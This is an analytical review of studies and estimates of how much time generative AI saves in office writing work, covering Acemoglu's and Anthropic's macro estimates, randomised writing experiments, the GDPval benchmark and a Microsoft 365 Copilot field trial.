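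In the published example, a programmer has to design a piece of accounting software and write up the design. The simulated worker's list has eight steps totaling 290 minutes, with an estimated saving of 115 minutes, or 40%, before irrelevant steps are removed. Outlining the core algorithm drops from 45 minutes to 20, while reading the existing code and documentation drops only from 45 to 35. None of the eight steps is checking the chatbot's output, so any allowance for that has to be included in the guesses about minutes saved.

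Splitting a task into parts can greatly change the estimated time saving. For taking restaurant reservations, a rubric that Wan and colleagues borrowed from earlier work gives a saving of 80–100%. The simulated worker gives 0–25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system or the telephone can do little to manage the waiting list.

Wan and colleagues count a saving as substantial if it is at least 25% of the task's time, half the threshold in the 2023 rubric. By this standard, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of US occupations, compared with 68.7% under the 2023 rubric. Drafting reports and emails is among the steps that most often produce large savings. The importance of writing in a job correlates at 0.75 with the share of its tasks where the saving is at least 25%, but at only 0.21 with the share where it is at least 50%.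 So in jobs with a lot of writing, moderate savings on many tasks seem more typical than very large ones.

Of the 7,159 tasks with a substantial predicted saving, 79.4% had little or no recorded Claude use, meaning less than 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude.ai. Wan and colleagues interpret this as untapped potential, and cite privacy rules and closed company systems among the obstacles to further savings. Some of it surely is, but an accountant who uses ChatGPT or Copilot also looks like a non-user in these data. Some of the predicted savings may not exist either, since a model estimated both the baseline minutes and the minutes saved, and nobody timed a real worker. As a partial check, 73.3% of the tasks with recorded use had a substantial predicted saving. For the rest, either people use Claude for small gains or the simulation missed something.

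### Acemoglu's calculation

To turn savings on tasks into a figure for the whole economy, economists usually start from Hulten's theorem. It implies that, to a first approximation, a cost saving on one task raises the economy's productivity by the percentage saving times the task's share of GDP. If AI makes a task 10% cheaper and the task accounts for 5% of GDP, productivity rises by 0.5%.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, applied this to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation multiplies four numbers.

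| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work in exposed tasks, weighted by wages | 19.9% | The 2023 exposure scores |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to do with AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on each such task | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of total costs | 57% | Industry data |

The first two factors give the share of work that AI changes within ten years, 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6%. The saving of 27% is the midpoint between a 40% time saving in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in customer support. It applies only to wages, so the saving in total cost is 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, capital as well as labour) of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year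 figure to roughly 0.5%, because both experiments studied tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. His GDP forecast is higher, at 0.9–1.6% over the decade in Wan and colleagues' summary, because firms also invest more when productivity rises.

The 23% is the least reliable factor for office writing. It comes from a study of when it is profitable to replace human visual inspection with image recognition, which often requires building a custom system for one workplace. A firm that wants help with emails can buy a subscription to a general tool. If using AI were profitable for every exposed task, the result would be 0.199 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 3.1% over ten years. That is more than four times the original estimate, under the same assumptions about what AI can do and how much time it saves.

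### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) reports a much larger result from a similar method. Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with Claude. The estimates averaged 1.4 hours without AI, with a time saving of about 80%. The estimated saving was 87% for invoices, memos and similar documents, about 95% for compiling information from reports, and only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly.

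Tamkin and McCrory then took the median durations for each O\*NET task and weighted each task's gain by its share of working time (also estimated by Claude) and by the occupation's share of all US wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. They calculated that US labour productivity, or output per hour, would grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years if everyone adopted the AI of 2025 and used it as Claude's users did. This would double the growth rate, which had averaged 1.8% a year since 2019. They present the figure as an exercise, not a prediction.

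Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are informative but rough. On 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a fairly good result, given that Claude was given only each task's title and description. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test covered only software work and only the time needed without AI, so there is no comparable check of Claude's estimates for office memos or for the time users spent with Claude.

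There are two other reasons to think 80% is too high. Claude estimated how long a professional would need to produce whatever the chatbot produced, including work the user would otherwise have done in a shorter form or skipped. If someone asks for a ten-page briefing but would have written only one page themselves, the calculation uses the time needed to write ten. People also bring the tasks they expect Claude to do well, but the calculation applies the saving to every instance of a task. An office manager may ask Claude for help with long memos and write the two-line ones herself, but the calculation assumes she saves time on all of them.

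In the January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) tested two objections to the estimate, using a million conversations and a million API records from November 2025. The first was that Claude sometimes fails. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API requests, so Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate. The second objection was that some tasks can't be replaced by others, so slow tasks hold back the whole job. Anthropic modelled this with an elasticity of substitution, which is lower the more a job's tasks depend on each other.

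| Extra growth in labour productivity, percentage points a year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Discounted for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks hold each other back (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The discount for failures is probably too small. Suppose a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with Claude and one attempt in three fails. If a failed attempt just saved no time, the average would be 28 minutes. But a user whose attempt fails has spent 12 minutes and still has an hour of work to do, which raises the average to 32 minutes. This assumes the user notices the failure.

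The larger sample also gave 1.8 points, but this does not independently support the original estimate. With a million conversations, many more rare tasks appear, so Anthropic had to decide how common a task must be to count. It chose a minimum of 200 conversations because that reproduced the earlier result. A minimum of 15 would have given about 5 points a year. The June edition contains no new figure for the whole economy, so the January revisions are still the latest.

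### Where the fifteenfold gap comes from

Extra growth of 1.8% a year adds up to about 18% over a decade. Tamkin and McCrory multiply this by a labour share of 0.6 to get a total factor productivity gain of 10.8%, about 15 times Acemoglu's 0.7%. Anthropic doesn't report the share of work affected, but if all the affected work is sped up by the average 80%, the share has to be about 11% to produce the published total.

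| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Time or cost saved on that work | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Gain entered for each unit saved | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.6 | 1.05 |

The estimates differ most in the saving on each task. Acemoglu takes this from experiments with human participants, while Anthropic uses a model to estimate it from transcripts. Tamkin and McCrory point out that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than theirs, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that one found a loss of time. They suggest this may be because the trials used older models or because their own method misses work done after the chat. The difference in the share of work affected comes mostly from Acemoglu's profitability factor. Without it, his share would be 19.9%, well above Anthropic's.

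The third row of the table follows from the formula Tamkin and McCrory use for each gain, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it. For small savings, this is nearly the same as the percentage saved. For an 80% saving, it is ln 5 = 1.61, about twice 0.80.

Suppose an employee spends ten hours of a 40-hour week drafting, and AI cuts this to two. The same week's work now takes 32 hours, so her output per hour rises by 25%. The logarithmic formula gives 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.40, which corresponds to a rise of about 50%. That would be right if she kept drafting for ten hours a week, producing five times as much text, and the extra text was useful enough to justify the hours. This may be realistic for a programmer with a long list of features to build, but few offices need five times as much text.

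Anthropic's version with an elasticity of 0.5 removes this assumption. With that value, its formula for an occupation reduces to total time before AI divided by total time after, as in the 32-hour week. For office text, the 0.6 to 0.8 points in the last row of the revisions are therefore a better guide than the original 1.8. They correspond to a 3.6–4.8% rise in total factor productivity over ten years, still five to seven times Acemoglu's figure. Most of the remaining gap comes from the saving per task and the share of work affected.

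### What the two estimates leave out

Acemoglu's calculation includes some checking time because its savings come from timed experiments. In Anthropic's estimate, checking time is mostly a guess. Anthropic instructed Claude to allow for time spent reviewing outputs, but the transcripts don't show any checking done after the chat ends, and Tamkin and McCrory say they can't account for validation. This omission may be large. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Most of them presumably don't read it all, which saves time but lets more errors through.

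Tasks missing from the chat logs affect the two estimates differently. Anthropic's 2025 sample leaves out enterprise software and competing products, and any task missing from it counts as zero gain, which lowers the estimate. Acemoglu's exposure scores cover every task in O\*NET, whether or not anyone has tried AI on it.

Both calculations also hold the technology fixed. Acemoglu's inputs are based on the models of 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic's on those of late 2025. Better models would raise the share of exposed tasks, the saving on each and the success rate, so in this respect both estimates are too low for a ten-year horizon. The size of the underestimate depends on the task. For the travel-expenses memo, better drafting would save little extra time, but a model that also found the amounts would save a lot.

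Neither figure accounts for new tasks that AI creates or for firms reorganising their work around it. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, adds new tasks to the model and lets readers choose how capable AI becomes and how widely firms use it by 2030. The results range from business as usual, through growth at about twice the normal rate, to growth faster than any in economic history, with worse wages and job prospects for knowledge workers in the fastest cases. The answer therefore depends mainly on the reader's assumptions about future AI, and much less on the time today's tools save.

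## The professional writing experiment and its successors

The 40% time saving in Acemoglu's calculation comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which reports the experiment that most later work on AI and office writing starts from. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then doctoral students in economics at MIT, ran it in January and February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and used GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those of 2026.

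The experiment included 453 college-educated professionals recruited through the survey platform Prolific. About four in ten were managers, and the rest were grant writers, consultants, data analysts, marketers and human resources staff. Each participant did two writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a cover letter for a grant application or an email about a company reorganisation. Each task was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, and most participants said they had done similar work before.

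All participants did the first task without AI. A randomly chosen half then signed up for ChatGPT, received some guidance, and were allowed to use it on the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents, so that both groups had the same inconvenience between tasks.

Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality. Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. One bonus scheme paid $1 per grade point, and another paid an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. ChatGPT saved about as much time under both schemes, so the time savings did not depend on people settling for mediocre work.

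On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group 17. Noy and Zhang put the saving at 11 minutes, or 40%, after adjusting for the first task. Grades rose from 3.8 to 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, which they report as an 18% gain in quality. That percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same grades ran from 0 to 6, the gain would be roughly 25%. They also report the gain as 0.45 standard deviations, which doesn't depend on the starting point.

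The 40% time saving is an intent-to-treat estimate. In the group allowed to use ChatGPT, 80% used it, as did 10–20% of the control group. Dividing the 11-minute saving by the 60 to 70 percentage point gap in use gives a saving of 16 to 18 minutes for users, or around 60% of the control group's time. The 40% figure therefore understates the time saved when people actually use AI for tasks like these, though ordinary office tasks may differ.

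### Skill or copying

Weaker writers gained more from ChatGPT. In the control group, each additional point on the first task predicted 0.41 additional points on the second. With ChatGPT, this advantage shrank to 0.14 points. Participants with low grades on the first task gained one to two points, while those with high grades did not improve. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT mostly wrote participants' answers for them rather than helping the weaker participants write better. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting its first output unedited. Another 53% reported editing, but minute-by-minute snapshots show that they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. Most edits were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. People who spent longer on the text after pasting did not get better grades, and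 ChatGPT users scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had mixed in for grading.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the grades of the 80% who used ChatGPT had nothing to do with their own ability, and the other 20% wrote as before. Because the decision to use ChatGPT was unrelated to the first grade, the better writer's advantage would fall from 0.41 points to 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08. The measured 0.14 is close to that, and its margin of error includes 0.08, so for most of the group the second grade reflected ChatGPT's output rather than the writer's own ability.

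del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, call this "passive pasting" and see it as a sign of automation, not learning. An employer who only needs the text may not mind. It matters more when the writer later has to explain the text to someone.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested this by taking the AI away after a work task. In late 2025, they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem from a report with text, a chart and a table, and proposing a solution. About half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Everyone then answered questions without AI. In the first, the boss had not yet read the email and asked what the root cause of the problem was.

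AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated participants much more clearly in their emails than in what they could explain afterwards. Without AI, the emails of the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those of the less educated. With AI, the gap was 75% smaller, at 0.14. Of those who used the assistant, 64% pasted in its text in full. In the later explanations, which everyone gave without AI, the gap was 0.20 standard deviations among those who had just used it and 0.30 among those who had never had it, a difference that could be due to chance.

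The less educated participants did slightly better on the questions without AI if they had had it for the earlier task, so using it did no immediate harm. But the benefit depended on how they used it. Cruces and colleagues found that, among people who had asked the assistant for help with most parts of the task, those who spent a long time on it wrote emails as good as those who spent little, but scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the questions without AI. People chose how long to spend, so some of this gap may reflect other differences between the two groups, although it remained after the researchers controlled for education, age and work experience.

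One weakness of this study is that a language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers. Two economics students also graded a tenth of them, without knowing who had used AI, and their grades corresponded closely to the model's.

Copying AI text narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers only when the text is good. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, reviews the earlier experiments and finds that AI evened out performance where its output was reliably good or carried expertise that weaker users lacked. Results were often worse where users had to decide which suggestions to accept. In an experiment in Kenya, for instance, AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly.

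### What the tasks left out

Noy and Zhang point out that their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well. The instructions were short and complete, so a participant could paste them in and get a usable answer. The texts needed no knowledge of a particular company or customer, because the anonymous participants had none.

Errors also carried little penalty. The tasks did not require precise facts, and MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* reports that the researchers did not think hiring fact-checkers was feasible. An invented figure in a press release could lower the grade only if an evaluator noticed it. If each participant using ChatGPT had spent five more minutes verifying the text, their average time would have risen from 17 minutes to 22, and the time saved would have been about 19%, half the published figure.

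The bonuses encouraged people to produce good generic text quickly. Noy and Zhang note that office workers usually work towards promotion, which may reward visible effort or a recognisable personal style, and ChatGPT is less useful when either is rewarded.

Follow-up surveys give some evidence on real jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. Participants used it for tasks such as writing recommendation letters, replying to customers and drafting emails. People don't usually keep using a tool that wastes their time, so some of the benefit probably carried over to their jobs. But they rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 at work, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who didn't use it said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly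 because it lacked information about their customers or products.

The gap between the groups also shows how new the tool was. Nearly a third of the participants had never heard of ChatGPT, and a single session changed what they did at work for months. People so new to the tool are now hard to find. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues suspected 13% of the control group of using AI, even though they had told the group not to use outside help.

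### Savings by type of task

A small experiment at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, shows how much the saving can vary from one short text to another. In *Evaluation of Task Specific Productivity Improvements*, Freeman, Arriola and colleagues (2024) gave 63 employees four tasks in April 2024. Half could use the company's own assistant, based on GPT-3.5, and paste in its output. The others had to type everything.

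The median time for summarising an article fell 69%, from 248 seconds to 77. Writing instructions for a simple task took 46% less time and outlining a presentation took 25% less, although the reduction for the outline just missed statistical significance. Writing an email to a supervisor took 204 seconds instead of 211, a 3% reduction that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

AI probably saved so little time on the email because the email was short. The median length without AI was 81 words, and workers have to type much of the same content into the prompt. For a summary, the content is already in the article. However, the 77 seconds spent on the summary included writing the prompt, getting the answer and pasting, so few people can have carefully compared the summary with the article.

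The emails written with AI were also more than four times as long, with a median of 355 words. At 240 words a minute, the supervisor would need over a minute to read the additional text, about ten times as long as the sender saved. Freeman and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the texts, and it gave the AI group higher marks, but a busy supervisor might not have done so.

Accuracy matters more when workers have to find things out. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 128 employees of a multinational industrial company did three tasks, labelled knowledge acquisition, packaging and creation. These seem to be researching information, summarising it and developing new ideas, the tasks described in the University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work*, a project page for what appears to be the same study. The study on that page was conducted with the equipment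 maker Liebherr between 2024 and mid-2025.

AI made all three tasks faster. For summaries and new ideas, quality rose and the differences between workers shrank, mainly because the weaker ones improved. For research, quality fell and the differences between workers grew. This is what one would expect if most people copy the output, because a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one and only some users will catch it. Measuring only time would have shown a productivity gain on the research task too. According to the Ulm page, work done with AI can also become more alike, which is another likely effect of many people pasting from one model.

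Some results for research tasks are better. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a randomised trial with two tasks, found AI better suited to finding information in complex documents than to analysing data. The result may differ from Klier's because a model given the right document can take the facts from it, while a model asked an open question relies on its training or on what it finds.

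Lawyers work with long texts in which mistakes can have serious consequences, and AI models sometimes make up cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments, and those with GPT-4 worked much faster with little or no change in quality. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students took 30% less time at the same quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve quality. Even with a summary, a reader who needs the details may still have to go through the original.

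In a later drafting experiment, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two stronger tools. One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and the other was Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. The sample was 127 law students, according to *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, a dataset entry from Empirical Economics of AI. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, with some of the best results on persuasive letters and the analysis of complaints. At equal quality, this means a time saving of 33% to 57%. Students using o1-preview also made deeper legal arguments, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts.

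In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz discusses later experiments in which stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising their work with AI. Possible reasons include fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the tool. Such declines also narrow the gap between strong and weak writers, but employers wouldn't want to narrow it this way.

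| Text task | Study | Participants | Model | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases, short reports, delicate emails | Noy and Zhang | 453 | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | 40% |
| Short email to a supervisor | Freeman and colleagues | 63 | GPT-3.5, April 2024 | 3% (not significant) |
| Presentation outline | Freeman and colleagues | 63 | GPT-3.5, April 2024 | 25% (borderline) |
| Simple instructions | Freeman and colleagues | 63 | GPT-3.5, April 2024 | 46% |
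| Summary of an article | Freeman and colleagues | 63 | GPT-3.5, April 2024 | 69% |
| Legal drafting and analysis | Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | o1-preview and Vincent AI, 2024–25 | 33–57% at equal quality, in five of six tasks |
| Email diagnosing a business problem | Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 | GPT-4.1, late 2025 | 9–15% |

The time savings in the table are not larger for newer models. Argentine participants used GPT-4.1, which is much better than GPT-3.5, yet saved only 1 to 1.5 minutes out of about 10.5. They still had to read the boss's email and work out what to ask. Most of their gain was in the quality of their answers, where AI raised scores by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. The type of task seems to matter more than the model, at least across this range. Writers save the most time when they already have all the content and only need it in a different form.

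This also makes averaging across experiments risky. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, which make up a far smaller share of a manager's week.

### What current models can do

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. The most widely cited measure of their office work is GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years of experience. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. The model must produce a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field then compares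 the model's version with a human professional's, without labels, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were improving roughly linearly. By December 2025, experts rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the human's in 70.9% of comparisons. Arora (2025) examines this figure in *GDPVAL*.

Newer models do better still. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of the benchmark that compares models with one another, using Elo ratings like those in chess. The expected share of wins depends on the gap in ratings:

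*expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))*

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in February, which implies that it would win about 70% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to November 2026, has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1830. That 36-point gap implies a 55% win rate, and the margins of error overlap, so the two are practically level. The ratings don't include people. But GPT-5.2 already matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and later models clearly beat GPT-5.2, so the current ones would very likely score well above 70.9% against people.

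Even a very high score does not by itself mean that a model saves time, because nobody in these comparisons has to decide whether the model's work is safe to use. Suppose an analyst needs seven hours to write a report, and the model's version is good enough 70.9% of the time. If she takes one hour to brief the model and judge the result, and writes the report herself whenever it fails, she needs 1 + 0.291 × 7 = 3.0 hours on average, a saving of 57%. If the score is the same but briefing and judging take four hours because she has to trace every figure to its source, she needs 6.0 hours on average, a saving of 14%. If they take about five hours, she saves no time.

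The example also assumes, generously, that a winning report is ready to send. An expert may prefer the model's version for its clearer structure even though one total is wrong, and a version that lost might need only a five-minute correction. Expert preferences do not measure how long either document would take to fix or how much harm a missed error would do.

A GDPval task begins after someone has decided what the document is for and described it, so the comparison leaves out that part of the work.

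## Field experiments inside firms: Microsoft 365 Copilot and customer-support chat

Dillon and colleagues measured how AI changes office workers' working time in an ordinary week of meetings and interruptions. In their trial, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word and the meeting program Teams, to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months.

The researchers have since revised their paper. According to a summary of the revision, Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, 80% of the workers with a licence used Copilot. In the second half of the trial, these users spent about two fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 17%. They also worked less outside regular hours. Averaged over everyone who was offered Copilot, email time fell by 1.4 hours a week, or 12%. The researchers found no clear change in the number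 or mix of tasks people did.

The 1.4-hour fall in recorded email time is 3.5% of a 40-hour week, but some of it may not be time saved.

### Licences by lottery

The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when Copilot was new and firms could buy only a few licences. Each firm agreed to assign at least 50 licences by lottery and recruited at least twice as many workers as it had licences to assign. Workers who won a licence could choose whether and how to use Copilot, while the rest kept their existing tools. In firms that shared job titles, participants were mostly early- to mid-career staff such as analysts and project managers.

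Microsoft's records for these workers start in May 2023, at least four months before anyone received a licence. Dillon et al. could therefore use difference-in-differences, with workers at the same firm who lost the licence lottery as the comparison group.

### What counts as an hour of email

Outlook records events such as opening a message, not effort. Dillon and colleagues estimated hours by grouping these events into sessions. Suppose a worker opens messages at 9:00, 9:12 and 9:20, closes the last one at 9:23 and opens nothing more until 10:00. Her session lasts from 9:00 to 9:23, even if she spent most of the time between the first two messages on a spreadsheet. If she leaves the last message open and goes to a meeting, the session ends at 9:35, after 15 minutes without a new message. If she opens a single message and takes 40 minutes to answer it, only the first 15 count.

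By this measure, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial, or roughly 4.4 minutes for each of the 157 or so messages they opened. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on 56 of the firms, counted only the time a message was open for reading, which came to 2.8 hours a week, or 1.2 minutes per message. A licence reduced this reading time by 12 minutes a week (7%), and by 31 minutes (18%) for people who used Copilot.

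Reading therefore explains only a small part of the fall in session time. The rest, roughly an hour a week per licence holder, must come from writing replies, searching, or gaps between messages that no longer fall inside a session. The gaps could matter a lot. The session measure counts a worker who glances at her inbox every 14 minutes all morning as doing email the whole time. If Copilot's summaries let her check only twice, her recorded email time falls by hours, although she may have spent only a few minutes less on email.

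In the May 2025 version of the main paper, workers with Copilot handled their email in fewer sessions, and the offer of a licence added 1.4 hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without Outlook. Email time within the working day fell by only about one hour. Concentration time can grow by more than email time falls because two 20-minute gaps, neither long enough to count, can join into one 40-minute block. Fewer interruptions may well be valuable, but workers can spend these blocks in meetings or at lunch, so the measure can overstate how long they spend concentrating.

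The workers replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they weren't simply neglecting their inboxes. In the companion paper, Dillon and colleagues found that managers with a licence opened ten fewer messages a week, while other staff with one mainly spent less time on each message. A manager who reads a summary instead of ten messages is relying on it to include what she needs to know.

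### From 3.6 hours to two

In the May 2025 version, users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, nearly twice the figure in the revision. The intent-to-treat estimate was 1.3 hours, almost the same as the later 1.4. The figure for users changed because the revision defined a user differently, while the behaviour in the data was nearly the same.

In May, Dillon and colleagues counted people as users only if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The effect on users equals the effect of the offer divided by the rise in the share of users, so the two published estimates (1.29 ÷ 3.56) imply that the offer raised that share by about 36 percentage points. The revision counts a much larger group as users, and its figures of 12% and 17% imply a rise of about 70 points.

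| Version | Effect of the offer | Rise in use due to the offer | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, use in at least half of weeks | 1.3 hours | 36 points | 3.6 hours |
| Revised version, wider definition | 1.4 hours | about 70 points | 2 hours |

If 80% of licence holders used the tool and the offer raised use by 70 percentage points, about one in ten workers in the comparison group must have used it. That fits the May version, which mentions that some of them obtained licences anyway.

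The May figure for regular users is probably too high because it includes time that occasional users saved. About 90% of licence holders used Copilot at least once, but half used it in fewer than 40% of weeks. If half of the licence holders were occasional users who each saved 30 minutes a week, they would account for 0.25 of the 1.29 hours, and the saving for regular users would drop from 3.6 hours to about 2.9. The revision's wider definition mostly avoids this problem, but it averages frequent and occasional users together.

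The effect of being offered a licence, which matters most to a firm buying licences for everyone, barely changed between the two versions. In the May version, its range of uncertainty was about 0.9 to 1.7 hours.

### Use varied more by firm than by habit

The average licence holder used Copilot in 41% of the weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% of licence holders just after the lottery, when some firms ran training sessions, and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Only 1.6% of licence holders used it every week.

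The share of weeks in which licence holders used Copilot ranged from 6.3% at one firm to 75% at another. Dillon and colleagues found that eight measures of workers' earlier habits, such as hours in meetings and emails read, explained 11.8% of the variation in use. Industry explained 4.5%, and the firm alone explained 25.6%. A statistical model with 66 firms can fit more noise than one with eight habits, but with nearly 3,700 licence holders, chance alone would explain only about 2% of the variation.

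Training and management are plausible reasons for the firm effect, but the researchers could not observe either. Firms also chose their own participants, some from a single department and others from across the company, so part of the effect may reflect who took part. The full model left about 70% of the variation unexplained.

The average licence holder used Copilot in 41% of weeks and saved 1.3 hours a week on email. If the saving is proportional to the share of weeks with Copilot use, it would be about 12 minutes a week at the firm with the lowest use and 2.4 hours at the firm with the highest. The real relationship is probably not this simple, but a firm that expects the average saving could easily be wrong by an hour or more in either direction.

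People used Copilot disproportionately in Outlook where few others used it, and more in Teams where many did. Copilot's meeting features may be more valuable when several colleagues have them.

### Meetings and documents hardly changed

The May version gives the most detailed results. The document figures cover only the 2,525 participants who regularly wrote in Word.

| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Effect of the offer | Effect on regular users |
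|---|---|---|---|
| Email time (hours) | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside the working day (hours) | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Time in Teams meetings (hours) | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Time in Word (hours) | 1.6 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

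The lack of a clear change in meeting time is surprising because people used Copilot in Teams more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that meetings may have become more productive, leading teams to move more work into them and offsetting the time saved. Another explanation they consider is that workers couldn't shorten meetings on their own. A worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone's agreement, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

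They favour the second explanation, partly because the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed. That explanation would be more convincing if workers with more Copilot-equipped colleagues had changed their meetings, but they hadn't. However, even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, so the trial included few teams in which everybody could have agreed to work differently.

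The evidence that Copilot speeds up work on documents weakened as the research went on. In the companion paper, Dillon and colleagues reported that Copilot users finished Word documents 12% faster. The May version covers more firms and restricts the sample to regular Word users. It also accounts for how workers at the same firm tend to change together, which widens the margins of error. In that version, the speed-up for regular users was about 5% and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

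These percentages also can't be compared with the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. They are based on the time from a document's first edit until 90% of all its edits are done, including nights and weekends. The average document took nearly eight days by this measure, although these workers spent only 1.6 hours a week in Word. A report may be finished a day earlier because a colleague sent her comments sooner, without saving anyone any working time.

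The only clear speed-up was in documents with several authors, which regular users finished in 25% less time, or about three days sooner. Documents with a single author took as long as before. If Copilot mainly sped up drafting, one would expect single-author documents to show the gain instead. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people felt more comfortable using AI to keep track of coworkers' edits and open tasks than to draft text.

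### Microsoft as author and vendor

Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft Research, and the fourth, Christopher Stanton, is at Harvard Business School. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and all the data come from Microsoft's products. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in results that show gains.

The lottery limits how much this could bias the comparison between winners and losers, but the firms still aren't typical, since all of them wanted to be early adopters. The researchers also reported no change in meetings and, in a revision, cut the estimated saving for users by nearly half, which one wouldn't expect if the study were written to promote the product.

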